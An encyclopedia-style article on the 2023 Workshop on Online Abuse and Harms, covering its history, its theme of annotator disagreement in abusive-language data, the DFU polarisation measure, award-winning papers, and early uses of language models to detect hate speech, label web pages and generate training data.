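# The 7th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH 2023) and the workshop's turn to harms of large language models

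## What was WOAH 7, and what was its theme?

The Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH) is a yearly research meeting about hate speech, harassment and other abuse on the internet, and about software for detecting it. The seventh edition took place in Toronto on 13 July 2023, alongside the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for research on the computer processing of human language. Its special theme was "subjectivity and disagreement in abusive language data". The theme of the eighth edition, held in Mexico City in June 2024, was "online harms in the age of large language models". Large language models (LLMs) learn from very large amounts of text and can follow instructions and write text.

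Most of the research at WOAH concerns abusive language detection, the automatic sorting of texts into categories such as "hateful" and "not hateful". A research team collects posts, and people called annotators label each one. The team then trains a classifier, a model that assigns texts to categories, on part of the labelled posts and tests it on the rest by comparing its output with the human labels.

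A dataset from the 2023 proceedings, which Chung, Röttger and colleagues (2023) edited as *The 7th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)*, shows the procedure at an ordinary scale. Nazia Nafis and colleagues collected 10,000 tweets in English and in a mixture of Hindi and English, and had annotators label them for aggression and for offensive language. The annotators reached agreement scores of 0.67 and 0.74 on the two tasks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best classifiers then reached F1 scores of about 68 and 65 out of 100. (The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's alarms that are right with the share of cases it finds.)

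Agreement of 0.67 counts as substantial in this field, but it still leaves many tweets on which the annotators differed. Standard classifier training nonetheless requires one label per tweet. John Pavlopoulos and Aristidis Likas, in an abstract on ACL's *WOAH* page for the conference, describe a common solution, which is to label a post abusive if at least half of the annotators call it abusive. A post that splits five annotators three to two then gets the same label as one on which all five agree, and the classifier gets no information about the disagreement. The 2023 theme was about this step of reducing several judgments to one label.

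### From the Abusive Language Workshop to WOAH

A workshop like WOAH is a small meeting on one subject, usually a day long, held alongside a large conference. Its organisers issue their own call for papers, recruit reviewers, invite speakers and publish proceedings. Researchers use it to present work to the few dozen people most likely to have views on it.

The series began in Vancouver on 4 August 2017 as the Abusive Language Workshop (ALW). Waseem, Chun and colleagues (2017), who introduced the proceedings of *The First Workshop on Abusive Language Online*, wanted people from law, psychology, media studies and critical race theory to take part alongside computational linguists. They gave every paper at least one reviewer from outside the field. They invited two speakers, Carol Todd, who had founded an internet-safety organisation in memory of her daughter, and Brianna Wu, a game developer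 who had been a target of organised online hate. Neither was a researcher. The second edition was held in Brussels in 2018, according to dblp's *Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)* entry, and the third in Florence in August 2019, according to the Workshop on Abusive Language Online's *CFP*.

The workshop adopted its new name with the fourth edition, which met online in November 2020. Akiwowo, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) also opened a track for reports from civil society groups. They explained in *The Fourth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* that each year's theme guides the invited talks and the panel but does not restrict the papers, which can be about anything within the workshop's general subject. An edition's theme therefore doesn't necessarily show what its participants were working on.

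The fifth edition, in 2021, for example, kept the 2020 theme of social bias and unfairness in detection systems. WOAH explained on its 2021 website that it chose this theme because many systems make more errors on some groups' writing than on others', for instance on posts in African American English, so a tool meant to protect people can add to the injustice. *The 5th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* (Davani, Kiela et al., 2021) had speakers whose work fit the theme, such as Deb Raji, who works on auditing AI systems, and Murali Shanmugavelan, who studies caste in digital culture. Several papers dealt with bias, but others fell outside the theme. One presented a dataset of offensive language in Nepali, and another studied how users' language changed after Reddit banned their forum. The edition's shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same data, was about hateful memes.

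The sixth edition met in Seattle on 14 July 2022, and its theme was abuse in languages for which researchers have little data. *The Sixth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* (Narang, Davani and colleagues, 2022) lists a keynote by four members of Google's Jigsaw unit with "multilingual large language models" in its title. The talk was about Perspective, Jigsaw's service for detecting toxic comments, and the new model that had let it expand to ten more languages. The term "large language models" was therefore in a WOAH programme before ChatGPT existed, but it referred to a better way of detecting abuse.

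The introductions to the proceedings allow a rough comparison of size:

| Edition | Place | Submissions | Accepted | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (2017) | Vancouver | 21 | 14 | – |
| 4th (2020) | online | 53 | 24 | social bias in abuse detection |
| 5th (2021) | online | 48 | 24 | social bias in abuse detection |
| 6th (2022) | Seattle | 47 | 24 | abuse in low-resource settings |
| 7th (2023) | Toronto | 55 | 25 | subjectivity and disagreement |

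The 2023 edition received the most submissions of these five, though only two more than in 2020. The submission numbers show no surge of interest in the months after ChatGPT's release.

### The theme and its timing

In WOAH's *First Call for Papers*, the organisers explained the 2023 theme by saying that hate speech and other abuse are "highly subjective". They wanted papers that "analyse, address or make use of this subjectivity", which allowed for different views of disagreement among annotators without favouring one. A researcher who thinks of disagreement as a defect in the data will try to reduce it, perhaps with sharper definitions or better instructions to annotators. Someone who thinks that annotators disagree because they have different lives and values will want to keep the disagreement, and may train a model to predict it.

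Earlier editions of the workshop had also covered the subject. The 2020 programme included a paper by Ian Kivlichan and colleagues on how annotators' identity affects what they perceive as toxic, and two papers on annotator bias by Maximilian Wich, Hala Al Kuwatly and Georg Groh. In 2021 Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran presented work on modelling annotators' different perspectives in hate speech data. Davani later co-organised the 2023 edition, and Prabhakaran spoke at it. The 2023 organisers seem to have made a theme of a question that people around WOAH had been asking for some years.

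Besides the theme, the call listed five standing topics: detection methods, biases and limitations of existing models and datasets, new datasets and taxonomies, the dynamics of abuse and its effects on communities, and the social, legal and ethical aspects of moderation. None mentions language models or machine-generated abuse. WOAH's *Second Call for Papers* repeated the list unchanged.

WOAH's organisers may have chosen the theme before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ACL's *Joint Call for Workshop Proposals* for 2023 set 15 November as the deadline for proposals and 14 December as the date for decisions, so the organisers would have submitted theirs about two weeks before the release. ACL also wanted proposals that could be turned into a call for papers within a week of acceptance, which makes it fairly likely that WOAH's proposal already included a theme. This is an inference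 from the timetable, because the calls do not record when the theme was chosen. The organisers could have added or changed it in December or later.

The calls themselves are easier to date. ACL and two sister conferences shared one pool of proposals, and their workshop chairs decided which workshop went where, so a call that names ACL 2023 as the host can hardly be older than mid-December 2022. Both calls went out before the submission deadline they give, 2 May 2023, which WOAH later moved to 9 May. Whenever the organisers picked their theme, ChatGPT was almost certainly already public when they sent out a list of topics that left out language models. One shouldn't read too much into the omission. The topic "New models or methods for detecting abusive and harmful online content" left room for anyone who wanted to use an LLM as a detector, and some authors did, but research on abuse that LLMs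 produce had no such obvious place on the list.

### The edition in Toronto

Five people organised WOAH 7: Yi-Ling Chung of the Alan Turing Institute, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani of Google, Debora Nozza of Bocconi University, Paul Röttger of the University of Oxford, and Zeerak Talat. The first call lists Talat at the Digital Democracies Institute of Simon Fraser University, while the proceedings list Talat as an independent researcher. Davani and Talat were also among the organisers in 2022.

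The organisers accepted 25 of the 55 submissions, or 45%. Nineteen appear in the proceedings as archival papers. The other six are non-archival, which means they were presented at the workshop but not published in its proceedings. This option suits unfinished work and work that has appeared elsewhere. The workshop also included 12 papers from Findings, the companion volume for papers that the main ACL conference accepts outside its main programme. These did not go through WOAH's own selection, and they brought the total to 37.

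The accepted papers were as varied as in earlier years. Michael Yoder and colleagues examined how members of the largest forum for "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, talk about women and minorities. Juan Vásquez and colleagues built a collection of tweets in Mexican Spanish for detecting hatred of LGBT people, because the only Spanish collection they had found covered the dialects of Spain, where the insults are different. Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed 63 resources for detecting gender-based violence online and found that most of them lacked a grounding in theory and had little input from the people affected. Several papers addressed a long-standing problem in the field, that a classifier trained on one dataset tends to do badly on another.

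The six non-archival papers, whose abstracts are on ACL's page, added some kinds of material that the proceedings lack. Hellina Hailu Nigatu and Inioluwa Raji audited YouTube's search results and recommendations in low-resource languages and interviewed users in Ethiopia. Their early findings were that moderation fails in these languages and that the recommendation system spreads the harm further. Anh Vu and colleagues described a database of more than 53 million posts from 12 extremist forums, going back two decades. Two other papers, by Pavlopoulos and Likas and by Davani and colleagues, focused on disagreement between annotators.

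The theme shaped the day more than it shaped the list of papers, much as the organisers of 2020 had described. Chung and colleagues scheduled six invited talks:

- Dirk Hovy, who had co-organised the first workshop in 2017
- Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who studies the working conditions of annotators
- Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University
- Su Lin Blodgett of Microsoft Research
- Vinodkumar Prabhakaran of Google, a panellist in 2017 and an organiser in 2020 and 2021
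- Lauren Klein of Emory University, co-author of the book *Data Feminism*

A panel on subjectivity and disagreement discussed the same subject. Authors presented their papers as posters and in lightning talks of a few minutes each.

### The two awards

When WOAH extended its deadline, it announced prizes for the best general paper and the best paper on the theme, and promised the winners a talk on the day. The printed programme has a slot for "Best Paper Talks (General & Theme)" but does not name the winners. Two universities later reported that their researchers had won an "outstanding paper award" at the workshop.

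One of the two papers is about hatred of the poor. Svetlana Kiritchenko, Georgina Curto Rex, Isar Nejadgholi and Kathleen Fraser call it aporophobia, a word the philosopher Adela Cortina coined for the rejection, fear and contempt of poor people. As the University of Notre Dame (2023) reported, the team took several months of English-language Twitter posts and compared the words and topics in tweets about "poor" people with those in tweets about "rich" people. Many of the 100 words most strongly associated with the poor related to alcohol, drugs and mental disorders. The team also showed that most existing models for detecting social bias are much worse at detecting contempt for the poor than prejudice against groups such as women or immigrants. The study was exploratory, and word associations don't show whether a tweet is hostile or is a sympathetic remark about addiction. The result about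 detection models is more telling because it identifies a kind of abuse they miss. Classifiers learn only the kinds of abuse that people have labelled, and hardly any data had been labelled for aporophobia.

The other paper, by Md Tawkat Islam Khondaker, Muhammad Abdul-Mageed and Laks Lakshmanan of the University of British Columbia, is about detecting abuse on platforms absent from the classifier's training data. Earlier work mostly pooled data from several platforms and trained a model to make as few errors as possible on the combined data, but such a model can rely on language peculiar to one platform. Their method, SCL-Fish, combines two techniques. Fish is a training procedure that favours features that hold across platforms. Supervised contrastive learning (the "SCL") pulls the model's internal representations of abusive posts closer together, whichever platform the posts come from,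 and pushes them away from those of normal posts.

The team built this on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018 that is far smaller than the LLMs behind chatbots, and tested it on eight platforms that were not in the training data. According to UBC Computer Science's *Research on abusive language detection earns Outstanding Paper Award*, SCL-Fish beat the previous best models by 0.7% to 10.2% and took 1.2 times as long to train as Fish alone. The low end of that range is a small gain, but the method is still useful to platforms without labelled data of their own, because they have few other options and it needs no retraining for each new site.

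The two papers reported as award winners are quite possibly the ones behind the programme's "Best Paper Talks". If so, it is unclear which one won the theme award and which won the other announced prize. Neither university mentions a general or a theme award, and neither abstract deals with disagreement between annotators.

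## What did the 2023 edition show about disagreement over abuse?

*Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language* (Pavlopoulos and Likas, 2024) explains how a majority vote can damage training data. In its example, annotators rate a post from 1 (clearly civil) to 5 (very toxic), and 49% choose 5 while 51% choose 1. The majority vote labels the post "civil", but with a slightly different set of annotators the label would have been "toxic". Similar posts therefore get different labels more or less by chance, and the classifier has to look for a difference between them that isn't there.

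They trained an ordinary civil-or-toxic classifier on three datasets and tested it separately on posts where raters agreed and posts where they disagreed. On comments from news sites, the classifier had a 92% chance of ranking a random toxic post above a random civil one when raters agreed, and a 71% chance when they disagreed. The figure fell from 84% to 79% on Wikipedia comments, and from 75% to 73% on a small third dataset. Some drop is unavoidable, because the "correct" label for a post that divides raters is close to random.

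### Distance from unimodality

Sorting posts in this way requires a measure of division. Pavlopoulos and Likas (2022), in *Distance from Unimodality for the Assessment of Opinion Polarization*, had proposed one, and half a year later they presented it at WOAH in the non-archival *Distance from Unimodality* (2023). Ratings are unimodal if they have a single peak and the shares never rise again on the way out from it. The distance from unimodality (DFU) is the largest such rise. Let $f_i$ be the share of annotators who chose grade $i$, and $m$ the most popular grade. Then

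$$d_i = \begin{cases} f_i - f_{i-1} & \text{if } i > m \\ f_i - f_{i+1} & \text{if } i < m \\ 0 & \text{if } i = m \end{cases} \qquad \text{DFU} = \max_i d_i$$

The formula printed in 2022 has narrower ranges for $i$, which leave out the grades at the ends of the scale. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the definition of unimodality in the same article covers the whole scale, and *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) includes every grade when it restates the measure.

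Take two posts with an average rating of exactly 3:

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, share of annotators | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Post A, change on the way out from the peak | peak | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Post B, share of annotators | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Post B, change on the way out from the peak | −0.1 | −0.2 | peak | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Post A has a DFU of 0.3, whichever of its two equal peaks is the starting point. Post B has no rise, so its DFU is 0. (The ranges as printed in 2022 would leave out the large rise to grade 5, giving post A at most 0.1.) In 2024 Pavlopoulos and Likas added a normalised version, which divides DFU by the height of the main peak to give a value between 0 and 1. For post A it is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

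The standard deviation would also distinguish these two posts, but it measures how far apart the opinions are, not whether they form camps. Suppose half the annotators of another post choose 3 and the other half choose 5. The variance is 1.0, lower than post B's 1.2, although post B has one broad cluster and the new post has two separate ones. DFU gives the new post 0.5. People who study polarisation also seem to think in terms of camps. Sixty of them had rated how polarised 15 sets of opinions looked, and Pavlopoulos and Likas found that these ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with DFU and −0.12 with the standard deviation. Fifteen is a small number of cases, but the difference is very large.

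DFU misses some disagreement. It is zero when equal numbers of annotators choose each of the five grades, even though agreement is then very low. It is also always zero for yes-or-no labels, because no grade lies between the two answers, and many abuse datasets have only yes-or-no labels.

Pavlopoulos and Likas applied the measure to news comments that people in several countries had rated for toxicity. They repeatedly drew 1,000 posts with high DFU and 1,000 with low DFU, and in every draw the high-DFU posts had annotators from more countries on average. They suggest that the reason is cultural background or missing context, such as national news. This is weak evidence about culture, because they found no positive correlation between DFU and the number of countries across posts, and posts with more annotators will tend to have annotators from more countries anyway.

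Splitting the annotators into groups and checking whether each group's ratings are unimodal is a more direct way to find out who is in the two camps. Pavlopoulos and Likas did this in their 2024 paper with comments rated by LGBTQ, African American and control-group annotators. One comment described homosexuality and being transgender as deviations from normal behaviour. The LGBTQ annotators found it toxic, but the control group did not. Minority annotators were not always stricter, however. The control group objected to a comment that played on the stereotype of the brown-skinned terrorist, while the African American annotators rated it civil.

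### Culture, definitions and the spread of labels

Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz, Dylan Baker and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran studied the influence of culture on a much larger scale. According to the abstract from WOAH (2023), they collected judgements of offensiveness from 4,295 participants in 21 countries, grouped into eight geo-cultural regions. Judgements differed significantly between regions even after the team controlled for gender, age and socio-economic status.

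To see what might connect region and judgement, the team treated offensiveness as a moral judgement and measured each participant's moral concerns, meaning the kinds of right and wrong that matter most to that person. These concerns significantly mediated the regional differences, which means they statistically accounted for part of the link between where people live and what they find offensive. A mediation analysis can't prove that the concerns cause the judgements. The abstract also gives no effect sizes, and with over four thousand participants, even a modest difference can be significant. Still, the finding counts against recruiting annotators in one country, balanced by age and gender, and treating their majority judgement as the answer for the whole world.

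Annotators may also disagree because they don't know what the researchers mean. Pia Pachinger and colleagues compared how 23 papers define "abusive", "offensive", "toxic" and "uncivil", because the definitions overlap so much. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, had annotators relabel existing datasets under alternative definitions. Agreement remained "very inconsistent", and they concluded that the task is intrinsically subjective. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the result, since a lack of training or relevant knowledge could also cause disagreement, but the result does suggest that changing the definitions won't be enough to resolve it.

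Korre and colleagues also trained toxicity detectors on the original labels and tested them on the newly labelled texts. The detectors didn't always do better on texts from the same source as their training data, contrary to what other researchers had found.

If disagreement is here to stay, one option is to predict it. Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues (2023), in *Disagreement Matters*, one of the Findings papers in the Toronto poster session, start from a different idea of the correct answer. For them it is the spread of labels that a whole population of annotators would give a text, and the handful of labels in a dataset is a small sample of it. Their model, DisCo (short for "Distribution from Context"), receives a text together with the identity of one annotator, and learns to predict three things at once:

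- the label this annotator gave this text
- the spread of labels the text received from everyone who labelled it
- the spread of labels this annotator gave across all texts

The two spreads help because most texts have very few labels. If an annotator calls nearly everything offensive, for instance, the model can use that pattern on texts the annotator never saw. For a new text, DisCo makes one prediction for each annotator in its training data and averages these into a predicted spread. If a user needs a single label, DisCo takes the most likely label for each annotator and then the most common of those.

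DisCo was built to predict the spread of labels, and its results on that task were mixed. It came first on three datasets, but a rival that pools the labels of similar texts did better on the others. On every dataset, DisCo beat the other models that represent individual annotators. On a dataset about whether posts were meant to offend, it predicted the spread best, but its accuracy on single labels was 0.766, barely above the 0.759 of a plain network given no information about annotators. The F1 score rose from 0.19 to 0.85 on the same data, which is odd given so small a change in accuracy. Weerasooriya and colleagues suggest that a platform could send a post to several human moderators when the model predicts a nearly even split, a use that doesn't depend on single labels.

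DisCo gives every annotator the same weight, and its designers admit that they ignored the near-certainty that some annotators are unreliable.

### The dispute over hate and offence

Chung, Talat and three other organisers wrote in their introduction to the 2023 proceedings that people hold "diverse valid beliefs" about what counts as hate or abuse. At the eighth edition a year later, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argued in *Subjective Isms?* that this is the wrong way to think about hate.

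They first define a subjective judgement as one that rests on personal experience alone, so that no shared truth can overrule it. They accept that offence is subjective in this sense. An American is more likely than a European to take offence at the burning of an American flag, and neither is mistaken.

Racism, sexism and the other "isms" are different, they say, because these rest on stereotypes, which groups share. A researcher can catalogue a culture's stereotypes about women without believing any of them. So, at least for a given place and time, there is an answer to whether a sentence draws on such a stereotype, and it doesn't depend on how a particular reader feels. Hate and offence therefore don't always coincide. The claim that women need to be protected may offend few people, but it still treats women as inferior.

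Given that there is a correct answer, Cercas Curry and colleagues argue, annotators who miss it have either answered a different question ("does this offend me?") or lack the experience to recognise the prejudice. They cite a study by Larimore and others in which white annotators were far worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. On this view, treating both groups' labels as valid would teach the classifier a mistake. They recommend labelling hate and offence separately, asking annotators whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group, and recruiting subject experts or people with lived experience of the prejudice in question.

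The argument is compatible with the cross-cultural study. If isms are relative to a culture, judgements of them should differ between regions, and Davani and colleagues asked about offensiveness rather than isms. The argument is much weaker on how to choose annotators. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that belonging to the targeted group isn't always enough, that it may be impossible to know which characteristics make someone competent, and that norms are unclear in borderline cases. Those are the cases where annotators disagree, so someone still has to decide whose judgement counts.

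The best reply available to those who model disagreement is that they can keep every annotator's label without believing that every annotator is right. If Black annotators see racism that a white majority misses, a majority vote erases the evidence, and only a dataset with individual labels can show it. Cercas Curry and colleagues themselves mention with some sympathy two projects, by Gordon and others and by Fleisig and others, that model annotators in order to recover minority judgements. Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that DisCo could do something similar. With demographic information about the annotators, a user could leave out everyone outside a chosen group and get that group's predicted labels. The objection therefore applies to averaging everyone's labels and calling the result the truth, but much less to recording who gave which label.

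The reply also has some support from newer data on whether a definition grounded in theory would end the disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) is about sexism in YouTube comments from three Arabic dialects, those of Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Morocco. Three people who spoke the dialect natively judged each of the 6,731 comments. The written definition they followed includes reinforcing stereotypes about women and covers benevolent sexism, so it is close to what Cercas Curry and colleagues ask for. The annotators were careful. Each got at least 95% of the hidden check questions right, and on average they repeated their own earlier label 93% of the time. They still disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. A defender of the objection could answer that each group had two men and one woman, and that the men may have missed some of the sexism. That is possible, but the disagreement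 can't be explained by a failure to tell the annotators what sexism is.

Evidence from HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers label each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, does not clearly support either side. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined the 950 posts in its test set on which annotators disagreed. In 405 of them (42.6%), all the annotators considered the post harmful and disagreed only about whether it was "hate speech" or "offensive". Annotators also marked the words that justified their choice, and pairs who chose different labels often marked much the same words, sometimes exactly the same ones. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that annotators read the posts the same way but apply different thresholds. However, Cercas Curry and colleagues object to making annotators choose between "hateful" and "offensive", and on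 their account that choice should produce the same pattern. The proposed remedies are opposite, since Muhumuza and colleagues want a single graded scale of harm and Cercas Curry and colleagues want two separate labels. Neither remedy obviously resolves the disagreement over the other 545 posts, which at least one annotator labelled normal.

### Does modelling disagreement improve detection?

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of BERT on HateXplain. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from "soft labels", which give each label's share of the annotators' votes, so a two-to-one split becomes two thirds and one third. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and the team averaged these outputs to get a prediction.

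| Training | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, divided posts | Confidence when wrong between hate and offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Neither alternative helped with the divided posts, and the version with an output per annotator did worse on them. Accuracy is a rather harsh test of these methods, though, because it measures agreement with the majority and gives a model no credit for correctly predicting a two-to-one split. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the outputs also brings back a kind of vote at the last step. Still, the models that had learned from disagreement had lower confidence in their wrong predictions, which is useful if a platform wants to know which posts to pass to a person.

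Bazaid and Zubiaga scored their models on the split among annotators as well as on the majority label. They trained two Arabic language models in the same three ways. The average F1 score on the majority label, across all three dialects together, barely differed, at 0.765 with ordinary training and 0.774 with either alternative. The gap between the predicted and actual share of annotators who said "sexist" shrank only slightly, from about 25 percentage points to 23 with soft labels and 22 with an output per annotator. With soft labels, predictions moved closer to the annotators on contested comments but further away on unanimous ones. No version could reliably identify the contested comments.

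Their comparison with a general-purpose LLM, GPT-5.6 Terra, is perhaps more worrying for anyone who relies on majority-label scores. It scored slightly higher than the best of the Arabic models trained on majority labels (0.799 against 0.771), but it wrongly flagged religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. The scores don't show this difference, which would matter a great deal to a moderator.

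Teams that tried to predict the judgements of individual annotators or groups report better results. Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues (2025) gave DisCo extra information about each annotator for the Learning With Disagreements competition, and found that it predicted both the spread of labels and individual judgements substantially better. Xu, Derricks and colleagues, in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model that sends a text through different sub-networks depending on the annotator's demographic group. It did especially well on datasets with a lot of disagreement. Modelling disagreement seems to help mainly users who want to know how people will disagree, and much less those who want a better guess at the majority label.

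A shortage of labels may limit all of these methods. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tested whether any grouping of annotators, with at least three people per group, could explain the division over a comment. In a toxicity dataset with five annotators per comment, no grouping explained the division over some comments. They found no such comments in two datasets of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, which have 70 or more annotators per item, although those conversations were also less divisive. They estimate that reliably attributing disagreement to groups takes up to about 20 annotators per text, but many datasets in the field have three to five.

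## What part did language models play in the 2023 papers?

Several papers at the 2023 workshop used a language model to get around the shortage of human labels. Language models were already familiar there, as many of the classifiers were versions of BERT that researchers had trained further on labelled posts. The newer approach was to give a model a written instruction, called a prompt, and use its answer. In some archival papers, the model detected hate speech or labelled texts that researchers then used to train a smaller model. In some Findings papers, it wrote the data or was itself the source of the harm.

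None of the 25 papers that WOAH itself selected was about harmful output from a generative model. Among the papers presented at the workshop in Toronto, only the Findings group included any work on that subject.

### Detecting hate speech without labelled examples

In zero-shot prompting, a model classifies texts without getting any labelled examples of the task. Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *Respectful or Toxic?*, tested this on eight hate speech datasets. With BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, it works like this:

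1. The researcher puts the post into a template, which consists of the post, the words "This text is" and a gap.
2. The researcher picks one word to stand for each category, such as "toxic" for hate and "respectful" for everything else. These words are the verbalizers.
3. The model gives each verbalizer a probability of filling the gap.
4. The more probable word determines the label.

The result depends heavily on the choice of words. On a dataset of comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, the large version of RoBERTa scored 70.3 with "positive" and "hateful" but only 36.2 with "respectful" and "toxic". These are macro-F1 scores out of 100, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and the non-hateful texts. To find the best pair for a dataset, a researcher needs labelled texts from it, but the method was meant to work without them. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tried 25 pairs, and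 "respectful" and "toxic" had the highest average score across all models and datasets, 42.7. That is a poor score, since tossing a coin would score about 50 on a dataset with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

Two newer models, mT0 and FLAN-T5, did better. Their developers had trained them to follow instructions on a wide range of tasks, so the prompt simply tells them to classify the text as respectful or toxic. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared them with Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity detector, and with a RoBERTa model trained on each dataset's own labels:

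| Dataset | mT0 | FLAN-T5 | Perspective | RoBERTa trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 54.5 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 91.3 |
| Dynabench | 54.1 | 58.1 | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| GHC | 56.1 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 59.6 |
| HatEval | 57.8 | 65.4 | 60.8 | 71.0 |
| HateXplain | 56.7 | 67.1 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| MHS | 74.7 | 79.4 | 87.9 | 90.5 |
| MLMA | 45.0 | 54.4 | 43.9 | 47.5 |
| HSHP | 54.0 | 64.4 | 56.3 | 76.8 |
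| Average | 56.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 69.8 |

FLAN-T5 beat Perspective on six datasets and the trained RoBERTa on three. However, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues point out that FLAN-T5's earlier training had included toxicity detection. They mention no such training for mT0, which did much worse. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training in toxicity detection carries over to new datasets than that a model can detect toxicity without such training.

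Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues hoped the method would help in languages with little labelled data, so they tested it on Spanish and Italian, keeping the prompt in English. FLAN-T5 scored 62.6 in Spanish and 57.3 in Italian, against 75.2 and 80.4 for an earlier model trained on labelled data. They call the Spanish result comparable, which seems generous for a gap of almost 13 points. In English, FLAN-T5 scored higher than the trained model, 65.3 to 41.6, but they attribute this to the trained model overfitting its training data.

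Two other archival papers on WOAH's conference page also describe ways to work with few labels. Yiping Jin and colleagues gave their classifier only the names of the categories. Janis Goldzycher and colleagues started from models for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Training such a model on a few labelled posts in the target language worked much better than training an ordinary model on the same posts. But it was hard to outperform a model first trained on English hate speech, unless the English data came from a different kind of text.

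General-purpose models have since matched specially trained ones on at least one task, detecting sexism in Arabic comments, which Bazaid and Zubiaga tested in 2026.

### GPT-4 as an annotator

Sood and Dandapat (2023), who worked at Microsoft, wanted to keep pages that promote hate or violence out of search results. Running a very large model on billions of webpages is slow and expensive, so in *Problematic Webpage Identification* they used GPT-4 only to label training data for a smaller classifier. Existing detectors had learned from short posts, but the pages in Sood and Dandapat's collection averaged about 5,350 tokens (words or pieces of words).

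To find such pages, they searched Google and Bing for about 45,000 posts from existing hate speech datasets and kept the top ten results for each. After removing duplicates, they had about 150,000 pages. They labelled 50,000 pages from sports and shopping sites as harmless based only on their web domain, and used GPT-4 to label another 90,000 for violence and for hate based on race, religion, gender or sexuality.

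Sood and Dandapat checked GPT-4 against 1,000 pages that two in-house experts had labelled by hand. On the pages that both experts labelled, their agreement was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for chance and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 78.1 with a basic prompt asking for yes-or-no answers. The score rose to 83.8 with more detailed instructions and a middle category for pages that discuss a sensitive topic without promoting hate, such as some news reports, and to 88.7 with a few worked examples added. The last figure is probably a little too high, because the examples came from the same 1,000 pages used to compare the prompts. GPT-4 did better on violence (91.0) than on religious hatred (84.1), which Sood and Dandapat attribute to the subtler language of religious hatred.

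They then trained Longformer, a language model that can handle long texts, on the labelled pages. Its F1 score was 87.6%, compared with 72.9% for a model trained only on short posts. But the labels on the test pages also came from GPT-4 or the domain rule, so the score measures how well the classifier reproduces those labels. If GPT-4 regularly misjudged some kind of page, the classifier would learn the mistake and the score would count it as correct. Testing the classifier on the hand-labelled pages would have been more informative.

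The web address may also have made the task easier. Longformer scored 76.9 with only the body of the page, and 87.6 with the address and title as well. Sood and Dandapat had labelled about 17,000 of the roughly 107,000 pages in the final dataset as harmless based on their domain, so the address is nearly enough to classify those pages.

Two experienced annotators at the same company are likely to share a definition, so the high agreement between the experts doesn't show that people in general would agree about these pages.

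Similar classifiers are now useful for building LLMs. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), which cites Sood and Dandapat as earlier work, audits the web text that LLMs learn from and finds a significant amount of harmful content. Its filter, HarmFormer, is also a version of Longformer and is meant to remove harmful text but keep text that merely discusses a harmful topic.

### Machine-written data

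Whether a remark is offensive can depend on who makes it and to whom. "Your English is very good" is a compliment from a language teacher to a student, but from a white man to a non-white colleague it can imply that the colleague must be foreign. No dataset paired remarks with contexts, so Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write one for *COBRA Frames*. They started with offensive statements from ToxiGen, a collection that GPT-3 had generated. For each statement, GPT-3.5 wrote several contexts, each with a situation, a speaker and a listener. It then explained the statement in each context, including the speaker's intent, what the statement implies about a group and how the target might react.

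The dataset has 32,582 entries, usually rounded to 33,000, but only 11,648 different statements, because the same statement appears in several contexts. Models wrote almost all of it, and human annotators checked samples. At least two of three annotators found 92% of 500 sampled contexts plausible and 97% of 567 sampled explanations likely to fit. All three agreed on 84% of the explanations. These are good results, but an annotator can find an explanation likely even if a person would have given a different one. Zhou and colleagues warn that the data may lean towards GPT-3.5's interpretations and neglect those of minorities.

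Zhou and colleagues also built a harder test from remarks that people had reported online as microaggressions (small, often unintended slights). GPT-3.5 wrote two contexts for each remark, one meant to make it offensive and one meant to make it harmless. They kept the 172 remarks for which all three annotators agreed on both contexts. A model given only the remark must give the same answer for both contexts, so it will be right exactly half the time.

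Their own model, a version of FLAN-T5 trained on the new dataset, scored 50.0% without the context. With the context, it scored 66.5% and a larger version scored 71.4%. The "29% accuracy drop" in their abstract seems to be the relative fall from 71.4% to 50.0%, which rounds to 30%, or about 21 percentage points.

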